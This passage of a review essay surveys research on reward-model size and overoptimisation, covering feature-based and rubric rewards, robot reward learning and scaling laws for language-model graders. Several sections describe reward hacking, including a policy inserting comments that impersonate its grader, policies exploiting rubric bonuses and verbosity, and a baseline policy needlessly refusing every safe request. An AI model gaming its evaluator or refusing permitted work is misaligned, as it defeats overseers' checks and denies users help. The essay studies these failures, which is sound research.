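An appendix to the paper reports results for the Flan-T5-XL version with fewer of its inputs, which Go and colleagues discussed at a reviewer's prompting. With helpfulness alone, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707. A single positive weight can't change which response scores highest, so the preference data had essentially no influence on this version's choices. Asking Flan-T5-XL "how helpful is this?" therefore accounts for 12 of the 15 points by which the full model beat the conventional one.

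Adding inputs changed the win rate little. It was 0.715 with three inputs, 0.754 with six, 0.735 with ten and 0.742 with all fourteen, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04. Go and colleagues suggest that 20,000 pairs may have been too few to fine-tune the conventional model robustly, while the prompted model could draw on what it had learned from far more text.

Two further results support that explanation. The DeBERTa models, which are conventional reward models trained on more data, won 0.829 of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 0.619 on SHP, ahead of the 14-weight Flan-T5-XL model on both. Go and colleagues also varied the grader from 80 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the same 14 inputs and the same number of fitted weights, and win rates rose steadily with the grader's size.

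The two models differed in their number of weights and in whether humans chose their inputs. The grader also kept all its general knowledge, whereas fine-tuning on a modest dataset may have damaged the conventional model's. Any of these differences could explain the result. The win rates were based on the judgments of another language model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the graders. No policy was trained by reinforcement learning, so the reward models scored only responses that an ordinary small language model might produce anyway.

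Go and colleagues did not test the effect of the coefficient count alone, which would require keeping the 14 ratings and changing only the function that combines them. For example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units would fit about 70,000 coefficients to the same pairs, using the same grader and the same human-chosen inputs. If its gold score flattened or fell sooner than the weighted sum's, the extra coefficients would be the cause. If the two models behaved alike, the inputs would explain the weighted sum's results. The network might even do better, since it could learn that detail is valuable only when the facts are right, which a weighted sum can't express.

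Named inputs don't guarantee sensible weights, either. In the Flan-T5-XL version, the regression gave readability a weight of −0.12 and relevance −0.06. The ratings overlap heavily, so a negative weight can improve the fit by offsetting another input. But a policy that optimises this score earns reward for being less readable as long as its other ratings don't fall.

### Letting a language model choose the features

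*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) removed one of the confounds by automating the choice of inputs. A language model proposed short descriptions that distinguished texts in the dataset from one another, and clustering removed near-duplicate descriptions. The method then added descriptions one at a time, choosing whichever most helped a second language model predict the texts. This selection used only preferred responses, without comparing them with rejected ones. Finally, GPT-4 rated responses on each description, and a regression fitted the weights as before.

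| Inputs | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by people | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

Having people choose the inputs mattered less than one might expect. Fourteen automatically chosen inputs roughly matched the accuracy of those chosen by people on SHP and came within 3.4 points on HH-RLHF.

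The last three rows come closer to the missing comparison, because the grader and the selection method stay the same while the number of weights grows tenfold. Accuracy rises with every addition, but the win rate does not. On SHP, going from 14 inputs to 50 raised accuracy by 2.1 points and cut the win rate by 13.5 points. The five-input SHP model was also the most consistent across separate halves of the data. Bravansky and colleagues think the larger models probably fitted noise and spurious correlations.

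That is what the case for limited capacity predicts, and it is a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone. The evidence is still thin, because the win rate on HH-RLHF barely moved and the published win rates carry no error bars. The method also picks its most informative descriptions first, so the later inputs may just be worse. Random error in the weights also seems too small to explain the result, since the 4d/N formula gives a typical error of only about 0.1 points for 50 weights and 20,000 pairs.

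### Rules, rubrics and rewards with nothing to fit

The reinforcement learning that Go and colleagues left out appears in work at OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely while still answering safe ones. They wrote simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The reward was

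total reward = standard reward model's score + Σ w_i × φ_i,

where the φ's are those probabilities and a few combinations of them. There were between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, to refuse firmly or to decline with sympathy. To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt and penalised any pair in which the better response did not lead by at least one point. The fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

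In a human evaluation after PPO training, the policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of the safe requests. A policy trained with human safety comparisons avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7% of the safe requests. On a score combining the two measures, the first policy got 97.1 and the second got 91.7. A policy trained with no safety data got 95.8, so the first policy's gain over it was modest.

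The first version of the human-data baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy immediately exploited this error. Such errors arise where comparisons are scarce, and safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The rule-based version avoided the error because its rules stated that refusing a safe request is bad.

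Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them to comparisons. Hand-set weights generally caused more needless refusals than fitted ones, but one hand-set version still matched the safety of the human-data baseline while refusing far fewer safe requests. These results don't show that a small model can replace a large one, because the rules were normally added to a standard reward model. The researchers expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

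Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, take the idea into those subjective tasks by writing a separate checklist for each prompt. A medical question might come with a list of facts to mention and warnings to give, each with a weight. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k,

where g_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The weights come with the rubric, so there is nothing to fit to preference data.

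The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. It had seen policies hack these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes additional computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) instead describes a rule-based reward for correct final answers or code that passes its tests, with an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. With only this rule-based reward, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

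They still needed a learned reward model for general requests, and trained one on 66,000 length-balanced pairs. But they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. They found that with longer use, the policy could start to hack the reward. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same division, with rules wherever a rule can verify the answer and a learned model for tasks such as creative writing.

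An answer checker is hard to exploit because it compares the response with a known right answer. The target-length reward that Singhal and colleagues tested also had no fitted parameters, but it measured only length. The drop from billions of fitted parameters to fourteen and then none therefore does not by itself explain differences in hacking among these rewards. Answer checkers also have gaps. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

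### When the policy hacks the grader

Fitting few or no coefficients does not correct errors in the language model that does the grading. By 2026, several groups had trained policies against such graders.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems, whose known answers give an exact gold standard. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The grader judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. Reward kept rising while accuracy first improved and then fell, because the policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the grader's assessments shrank from about 3,000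 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A fixed small language model will very rarely produce such a trick by chance, even in 256 attempts, so Go and colleagues' best-of-n tests were very unlikely to reveal this weakness in their graders, even if it was large.

A single bad term in the reward can be enough to cause reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric-based grader's score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8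 to 36.1.

The hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the irrelevant feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training, presumably because ordinary learning was already making the feature more common. A reward model therefore learns a spurious feature more easily when it correlates with quality, and a policy finds it sooner.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the verifier from errors in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained seven-billion-parameter policies on medical and scientific questions and had three frontier models recheck the verifier's marks. At intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine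 and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weaker one made them about seven times as often. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim that wasn't in the response, or accepted something that was merely on the right topic.

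The second problem persisted with a stronger verifier. In the medical run with that verifier, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

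The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which the optimiser increases scored attributes by reducing unscored ones. However, the link to the rubrics' composition is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once.

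Several proposals respond to the objection that graders can be hacked, and none depends on the number of coefficients. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the target keeps changing. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric visible, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. That difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked, so a developer could use it without paying for an outside panel.

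Kenton and colleagues added a critic, a second copy of the policy that criticised each solution and earned whatever reward the solution lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer checker, and it stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. However, the critic could still exploit the grader. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until the researchers capped its replies at 150 words or fewer.

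## What happens to a small reward network when it is made larger?

Go and colleagues' two reward models differed in their inputs and training as well as in their number of weights. Experiments with simulated robots can isolate the effect of size better. A small network can learn the reward from scratch, so all its parameters are fitted and pretraining can't affect the comparison. The simulator also provides a true reward to check the result against.

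*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that larger reward networks tended to produce worse policies when preference data were scarce and had mixed effects when data were plentiful. It named model capacity and spurious features as the two main sources of failure. The revised version, which appeared in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, puts the capacity results in an appendix and concludes only that a larger network doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

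### A reward that passes its test and fails in use

The study used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target on a flat surface. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it repeatedly scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a hand-written reward. Reacher's reward subtracts the distance between tip and target and the squared size of the action, so the arm should reach the target without wasting effort.

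To make preference data, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some of its actions with random ones, which produced attempts, or trajectories, of widely varying quality. They then compared every pair of trajectories in a set and used the true reward to label the better one. Forty trajectories gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only eight times as many trajectories. The labels contained no mistakes except in the experiments on noise.

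The standard reward network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It scored each step of a trajectory, and the sum of those scores went into the Bradley–Terry formula. A new policy then trained on the learned reward for a million steps.

On Reacher, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, yet the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward also rated the failing policy above the successful one, so better optimisation would not have fixed the problem.

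The arm had learned to spin because the learned reward rose slightly with its angular velocity, which isn't part of the true reward. If the weight on velocity were 0.01, a speed of 5 would add 0.05 per step, which would hardly affect any comparison in the training data. But the policy could spin the arm at a speed of 200 and gain 2 per step. In the Feeding task, the robot learned to spill the food in front of the person.

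This could not show up in the test pairs, because they came from 60 new trajectories generated in the same way as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* analyzes the same problem theoretically. A low enough test error guarantees a good policy in the worst case, but for any fixed test error, the resulting policy can still be bad under some data distributions.

### More parameters, with little and with plenty of data

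With Reacher's 13 inputs, the 128×64 network has about 10,000 parameters, and a network with three hidden layers of 256 units has about 135,000. Even the smaller network has about 13 parameters per comparison on the smallest dataset, so "small" here means something very different from Go and colleagues' 14 weights.

When trained on 780 comparisons, larger reward networks led to worse policies. Accuracy on held-out pairs tended to match policy performance, which suggests ordinary overfitting that a developer could have caught without training a policy. With 52,326 comparisons, the effect of size depended on the task. Only the Feeding policy improved steadily as the network grew. The Reacher policy improved at first, then became worse than the one trained with the smallest network.

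The late drop in Reacher matters more to the case for limiting capacity, because the labels were perfect and the data plentiful. But Reacher is only one task, and the tuning may have influenced the result. One appendix says the researchers carefully tuned the training settings for each network and dataset size. Another says they tuned the learning rate and weight decay coarsely, using only the medium dataset, to save computation. Weight decay limits effective capacity, so a setting chosen for one network size could easily make another perform worse.

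### Closer to the true reward, but only on familiar states

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward directly, using a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it because two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does "potential shaping", which adds

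γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. If Φ measures closeness to a goal, for example, the agent earns a bonus for approaching and pays it back for retreating.

EPIC first removes any shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

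where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random and E is the average over them. The shaping terms cancel in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707.

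The choice of transitions matters a great deal. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is multiplied by a factor K, which depends on how much more often the optimised policies make a transition than it occurs in the chosen set. If a policy spends 10% of its steps on a transition that makes up 0.001% of the set, K is at least 10,000 and the guarantee is too loose to be much use.

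Tien and colleagues therefore measured the distance twice, once on the states in the preference data and once on the states the policy visited during training. The correlations in the table are derived from the published distances.

| Reward network | Distance on preference-data states | Correlation | Distance on policy-training states | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×64 | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
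| 256×256×256 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward where it had data, but its output had no correlation with the true reward in the regions the policy reached. The smaller network was also poor in those regions, but its output still correlated somewhat with the true reward. If this pattern were general, it would be a good argument for limiting capacity, because an accuracy test on familiar responses can't detect this kind of difference.

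However, the published figures have no error bars and cover only one pair of networks. EPIC also has known weaknesses. It combines states and actions at random, so it tests a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data. The learned reward's values are inaccurate on such inputs, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is "sound", meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of rewards available in the task.

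The same reversal appeared when the researchers kept the network fixed and made some labels wrong. The reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the truth on the preference data (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the policy's states (0.164 against 0.130). Increasing the noisy dataset from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons made the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. The d/N rule predicts the opposite. More comparisons of the same kind evidently did not correct the reward on the states the policy visited.

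### Did larger networks push the policy further away?

In the appendix, Tien and colleagues also estimate how far each policy moved from the states in the preference data. They trained a classifier to tell the policy's states and actions from those in the data, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. They write in the caption that increasing capacity "may result in a much larger distribution shift", but the results are mixed. When the network grew from 128×64 to 256×256×256, the divergence rose from 25.4 to 32.8 in Feeding but fell from 64.2 to 57.7 in Reacher. In the table's remaining figures, the largest network, with four layers of 256 units, has the higher divergence in both tasks, at 88.9 against 22.2 in Reacher and 9.9 against 4.7 in Feeding.

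These estimates don't establish that larger networks generally cause more drift. The researchers also tried penalising drift by subtracting the classifier's estimate from the reward, at four strengths, but performance did not improve. The policy seems to have exploited the classifier as well.

### Removing inputs, and adding one

Limiting which inputs the reward can use had clearer effects than limiting the number of parameters. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs, including the angular velocities, have no direct role in the true reward, and Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors. Shrinking the network from 256×256×256 to 128×64 removes 93% of its parameters. Dropping the eight distractors from the 128×64 network removes only about a tenth of its parameters, but it prevents the network from using the angular velocities to reward spinning.

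Removing distractors generally improved the policy. Feeding was an exception, because its main spurious correlation involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The true reward uses that input, but a learned reward can still give it the wrong weight.

The first version of the study also fitted a linear reward to a small set of hand-designed features that closely matched the true reward. With 2,000 comparisons, the resulting policies succeeded 99.7% of the time in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. Adding the raw observations back made the learned rewards worse, even though it gave the network more information. Results were worse on Reacher than on the other two tasks, probably because its hand-designed features left out the size of the action.

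Leaving out something important can do far more damage than leaving in a distractor. The default inputs in Feeding omit what happens to the food. A reward network trained on them had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the true reward on the preference data, compared with 0.95 for a network that also received the food information. With the first network, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the person's mouth without keeping the food on it. Tien and colleagues could avoid this mistake when they removed distractors because they had the formula for the true reward, which a developer working from human preferences does not have.

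Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task, even with larger networks, more comparisons, no distractors and perfect labels. The policy hovered near the arm without scratching it. The true reward counts a scratch only when the tool touches the target, has moved more than a minimum distance since its last contact, and presses no harder than a set force. The reward network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions.

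The researchers then added one input, "scratched", which records whether a scratch has just happened, and performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network had learned simpler correlations that held throughout a trajectory instead of a rule that depends on several measurements at once. Comparing two whole trajectories gives little indication of which few moments made one better.

The helpfulness rating in Go and colleagues' model played a similar role. In both cases, the ability to recognise the relevant quality came from something other than the preference data.

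### Later experiments

The closest work to a follow-up on size is *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023), which shares an author, Brown, with the earlier study. Kalra and Brown replaced the reward network with a small decision tree, which sends each state down one of a few branches to a reward value. Trees and networks differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, but the difference in size is extreme. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track, the tree had about 17 fitted numbers.

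Policies trained on the reward from the tree, which had 17 parameters, scored at least 190.9 out of 200 on average, compared with 156.3 for policies trained on the reward from a neural network with thousands of parameters. But in the training data, the pole usually fell before the cart reached the end of the track, so the preferences contained little evidence that leaving the track was bad. When Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge, the tree-trained policies scored below 9 and the network-trained ones 20.7, though scores varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much. A policy trained on the true reward scored 172, so the tree's small size did not protect against the gap in the data.

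On two Atari games, the trees did worse than a convolutional network by the more robust of the paper's two averages. In one of the games, Beam Rider, both kinds of reward produced players that moved to the edge of the screen and survived without shooting. The tree still had a practical advantage, because Kalra and Brown could find the mistake by inspecting the tree before they trained a policy.

A different kind of reward learning, which uses demonstrations, gives some support to small networks. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that halving the width of a two-layer reward network, from 256 units to 128, lowered the average return only from 4,170 to 4,110. Shrinking the policy network hurt much more. But this method keeps updating the reward as the policy changes, which corrects the reward on the states the policy reaches.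 The result shows that a small network can be sufficient, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger one is easier to exploit.

Other researchers have reproduced the underlying confusion without varying network size, and have tried remedies that don't make the network smaller. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an irrelevant feature accompanies success. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still when the agent stops at the goal, but the water would also become still if the agent stopped anywhere else. The methods differed mostly in how many of five training runs learned the wrong goal. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the average return in a task with lava from 8.7 to 17.7, though the statistical evidence across tasks was not strong.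 *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead uses people's written reasons for their choices to direct the reward towards the relevant features.

### From robot arms to language models

Results in those grid worlds varied between runs, which is a reason for caution about Tien and colleagues' capacity results, since their study's main results averaged only three random seeds. They also compared just a few network sizes, the largest with about 200,000 parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated their size comparison with more seeds and separate tuning for each network.

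The robot policies also started from random weights, so they had no competent starting policy to stay close to. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train new policies from random weights. A language model already produces sensible text at the start, and developers can calculate its KL penalty from the probabilities of the trained and starting policies instead of using a classifier that the policy might fool. That should make wild behaviour like the spinning arm less common, at least under light optimisation.

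Some of the failure probably carries over, since a policy can push response length far beyond its range in the preference data, just as it can with the arm's velocity. Collecting fresh comparisons is not certain to fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues added trajectories from the latest policy over 50 rounds of retraining, and the policy still performed poorly while test error stayed very low.

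The effect of size itself is the result least likely to apply to language models. A robot reward network had to learn what "scratched" meant from the preference data alone, and extra layers gave it more ways to fit those data but no new knowledge. Extra parameters may have worsened results on Reacher, but a larger language model usually also has better pretraining, which can supply the kind of input that improved results on Itch Scratching.

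## Do larger language-model reward models resist overoptimisation better?

When researchers fine-tune reward models of different sizes on the same preference data, the larger ones generally lead to better responses and tolerate more optimisation before quality falls. This pattern holds in experiments with reward models of three million to 72 billion parameters. But these experiments vary the pretrained model and the number of fitted parameters together, so they don't show whether it helps to fit only a few parameters on top of a strong pretrained model.

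### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues used the setup of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The proxies were pretrained GPT-3 language models with a scoring head, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 90,000 comparisons. The six-billion-parameter gold model scored both answers in every pair, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as better, so the labels had none of the random disagreement found among human annotators. The reinforcement learning runs in the size comparison used no KL penalty.

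The researchers also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because they did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend. The published results therefore don't cover very small networks.

The paper gives an example of optimising against a weak proxy, using a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten answers, at 0.23, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

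Scores for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and measure gold reward from the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward fits

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are fitted constants, with different values for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

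For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β),

and putting this value back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of

α²/(4β).

The maximum gold score occurs at a distance of α/2β, though a caption in the paper gives this value as the score itself. The same steps for reinforcement learning put the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β × e^(α/β − 1).

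As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. The best-of-n α also changed smoothly with size, but a single α fitted all the reinforcement learning runs.

A lower β lets a developer optimise much further before the gold reward starts to fall. Suppose that α = 1 and a larger proxy lowers the best-of-n β from 0.25 to 0.20. The peak then moves from 4 nats (about 150 samples) to 6.25 nats (about 1,400 samples), and the peak gold reward rises from 1.00 to 1.25. In reinforcement learning with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. These coefficients are invented, but the fitted ones moved in the same direction.

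### What the coefficients say about noise

Gao and colleagues connect α with regressional Goodhart (the selection of random error discussed earlier) and β mainly with failures on responses unlike the training data. If this is right, larger proxies helped in reinforcement learning mostly because they generalised better to unfamiliar responses.

If the argument for few coefficients is right, small models should contain less random error. A constant α doesn't show this advantage, but it doesn't rule it out either. Like the small model in the earlier worked example, a small proxy could have less random error but also capture less of the true reward, which would leave α about the same.

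Gao and colleagues report no advantage for small models when data is scarce, although there should be one if estimation error is the main problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were close to chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The researchers also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. If so, size helps mainly by improving preference predictions, and a small model that predicted preferences equally well would be just as hard to exploit.

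A larger proxy might also score well because it resembles the gold model. Both are GPT-3 models, and a proxy with three billion parameters probably shares more of the gold model's errors than one with three million. Sharing those errors would raise the gold score without making the proxy a better match for what people want. The researchers acknowledge that correlations between reward models could prevent their results from applying to human preferences.

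### Results with other standards

This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) used reward models that score each step of a solution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, best-of-n selection with a one-billion-parameter model led to severe reward hacking. With a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept rising as n grew and was comparable to that of an eight-billion-parameter model. But the two smaller models were instruction-tuned and the largest wasn't, so they differed from it in more than size.

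*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, compares Bradley–Terry reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same seven-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with and without a correction for style. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected score. With the smallest, correcting for style lowered the score substantially, and the training curves showed that the policy was earning reward by writing longer answers. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

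The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model also scored about three percentage points higher on the AIME mathematics competition than the policy trained with the smallest. AIME problems have exact answers, so a bias shared by the reward model and the judge can't explain this gain. The differences on programming benchmarks were within one point.

Changes to training partly made up for the small reward model. A KL penalty alone kept training stable for 350 steps. Averaging the training loss over whole responses, which discourages growth in length, extended this to 550 steps. Squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1, so that outliers mattered less, extended it to 950. This change raised the uncorrected ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so some of the apparent progress probably still came from style. With the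 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without a KL penalty or squeezed rewards.

Making a reward model larger can help less when it is used to train a policy with reinforcement learning than when it picks the best of several existing answers (best-of-n selection). Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. The larger one gave better policies, but the improvement was modest and much smaller than the gains in best-of-n selection.

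Size also doesn't guarantee robustness when reward models differ in other ways. On the reward-hacking benchmark in *HARVE* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones from other families.

### Reward models that write a verdict

Many newer reward models are generative, which means they are language models that read two responses and write which one is better instead of producing a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether size also helps these models, using short stories written in response to prompts.

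Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes labelled as better. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel almost 22,000 other pairs and trained smaller judges on these, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

The researchers trained two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges learned to output the gold model's verdict directly. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first, and reinforcement learning rewarded them when they reached the right verdict. The two kinds therefore differ in training method as well as in the form of their answers.

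During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers discarded a pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Otherwise they used online direct preference optimisation to make the policy more likely to write the preferred story relative to the other. Every ten steps they saved sample stories, which the gold model compared to give each saved version of the policy an Elo rating.

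Elo is the rating system used in chess. A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The researchers fitted a formula to 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, scoring each run by the average of its five best Elo ratings. Each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, leads that correspond to win rates of 69% and 66%. Judge size varied only in runs with the four-billion-parameter policy, and the gains continued when the judge was larger than that policy.

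The rating changed unevenly with judge size. With answer-only judges, it rose from 1,467 at 4 billion parameters to 1,513 at 8 billion and 1,630 at 14 billion. With reasoning judges, it fell from 1,488 at 8 billion to 1,437 at 14 billion. Each combination had a single run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

Reward hacking appeared when a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With that gap in gold ratings, the gold model would choose the earlier policy's story 85% of the time. Across all combinations, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

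A policy could also behave oddly despite a high gold rating. When an answer-only judge of that size trained the policy, 94% of the stories it wrote when its gold rating peaked began with the same line. The gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so answer-only judges may share some of its biases. Raychev and colleagues also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the two kinds of judge on 80 pairs of stories. It picked the answer-only version in 42, which is inconclusive. That check didn't compare judge sizes, so the size trend depends entirely on the gold model's ratings.

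### The policy's size matters too

Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. With the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their peak gold score near the end of training, while the four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found little such effect. Their 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

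*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tabulates published trends with model size for seven kinds of risk. For reward hacking, larger reward models look safer, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a one-billion-parameter one when trained directly on preferences. But the table also cites evidence that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more often. A developer who enlarges both the policy and the reward model can't tell from these trends which effect will be stronger. Most of the comparisons in the table cover only two to five sizes in one model family, and Canale's own experiments don't include reward hacking.

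### Could larger reward models be smoother?

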